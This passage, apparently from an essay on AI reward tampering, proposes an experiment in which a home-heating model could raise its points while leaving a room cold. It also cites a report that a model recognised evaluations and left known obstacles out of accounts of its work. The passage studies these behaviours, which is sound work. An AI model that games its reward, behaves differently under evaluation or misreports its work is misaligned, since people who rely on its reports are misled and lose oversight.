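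An experiment could give the house model a clear instruction to warm the room, a running count of points, and an easy way to raise the count while leaving the room cold. If it raised the count this way at the first opportunity, with no earlier training on anything similar, it would look much more plausible that agents have no strong bias against the proximal model, which is the third of Cohen's six assumptions. If capable models consistently declined to do this after working out what the points depended on, that would be substantial evidence for such a bias.

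Such refusals would be weaker evidence if the model detected that it was being evaluated. Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quotes OpenAI as reporting that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, and that the new models were more likely to leave out known obstacles when they described their work. A person who relies on a model's report is like the heating program relying on its thermometer, because a favourable report may come from a finished job or from an omission. The person has to inspect the work itself to tell which.
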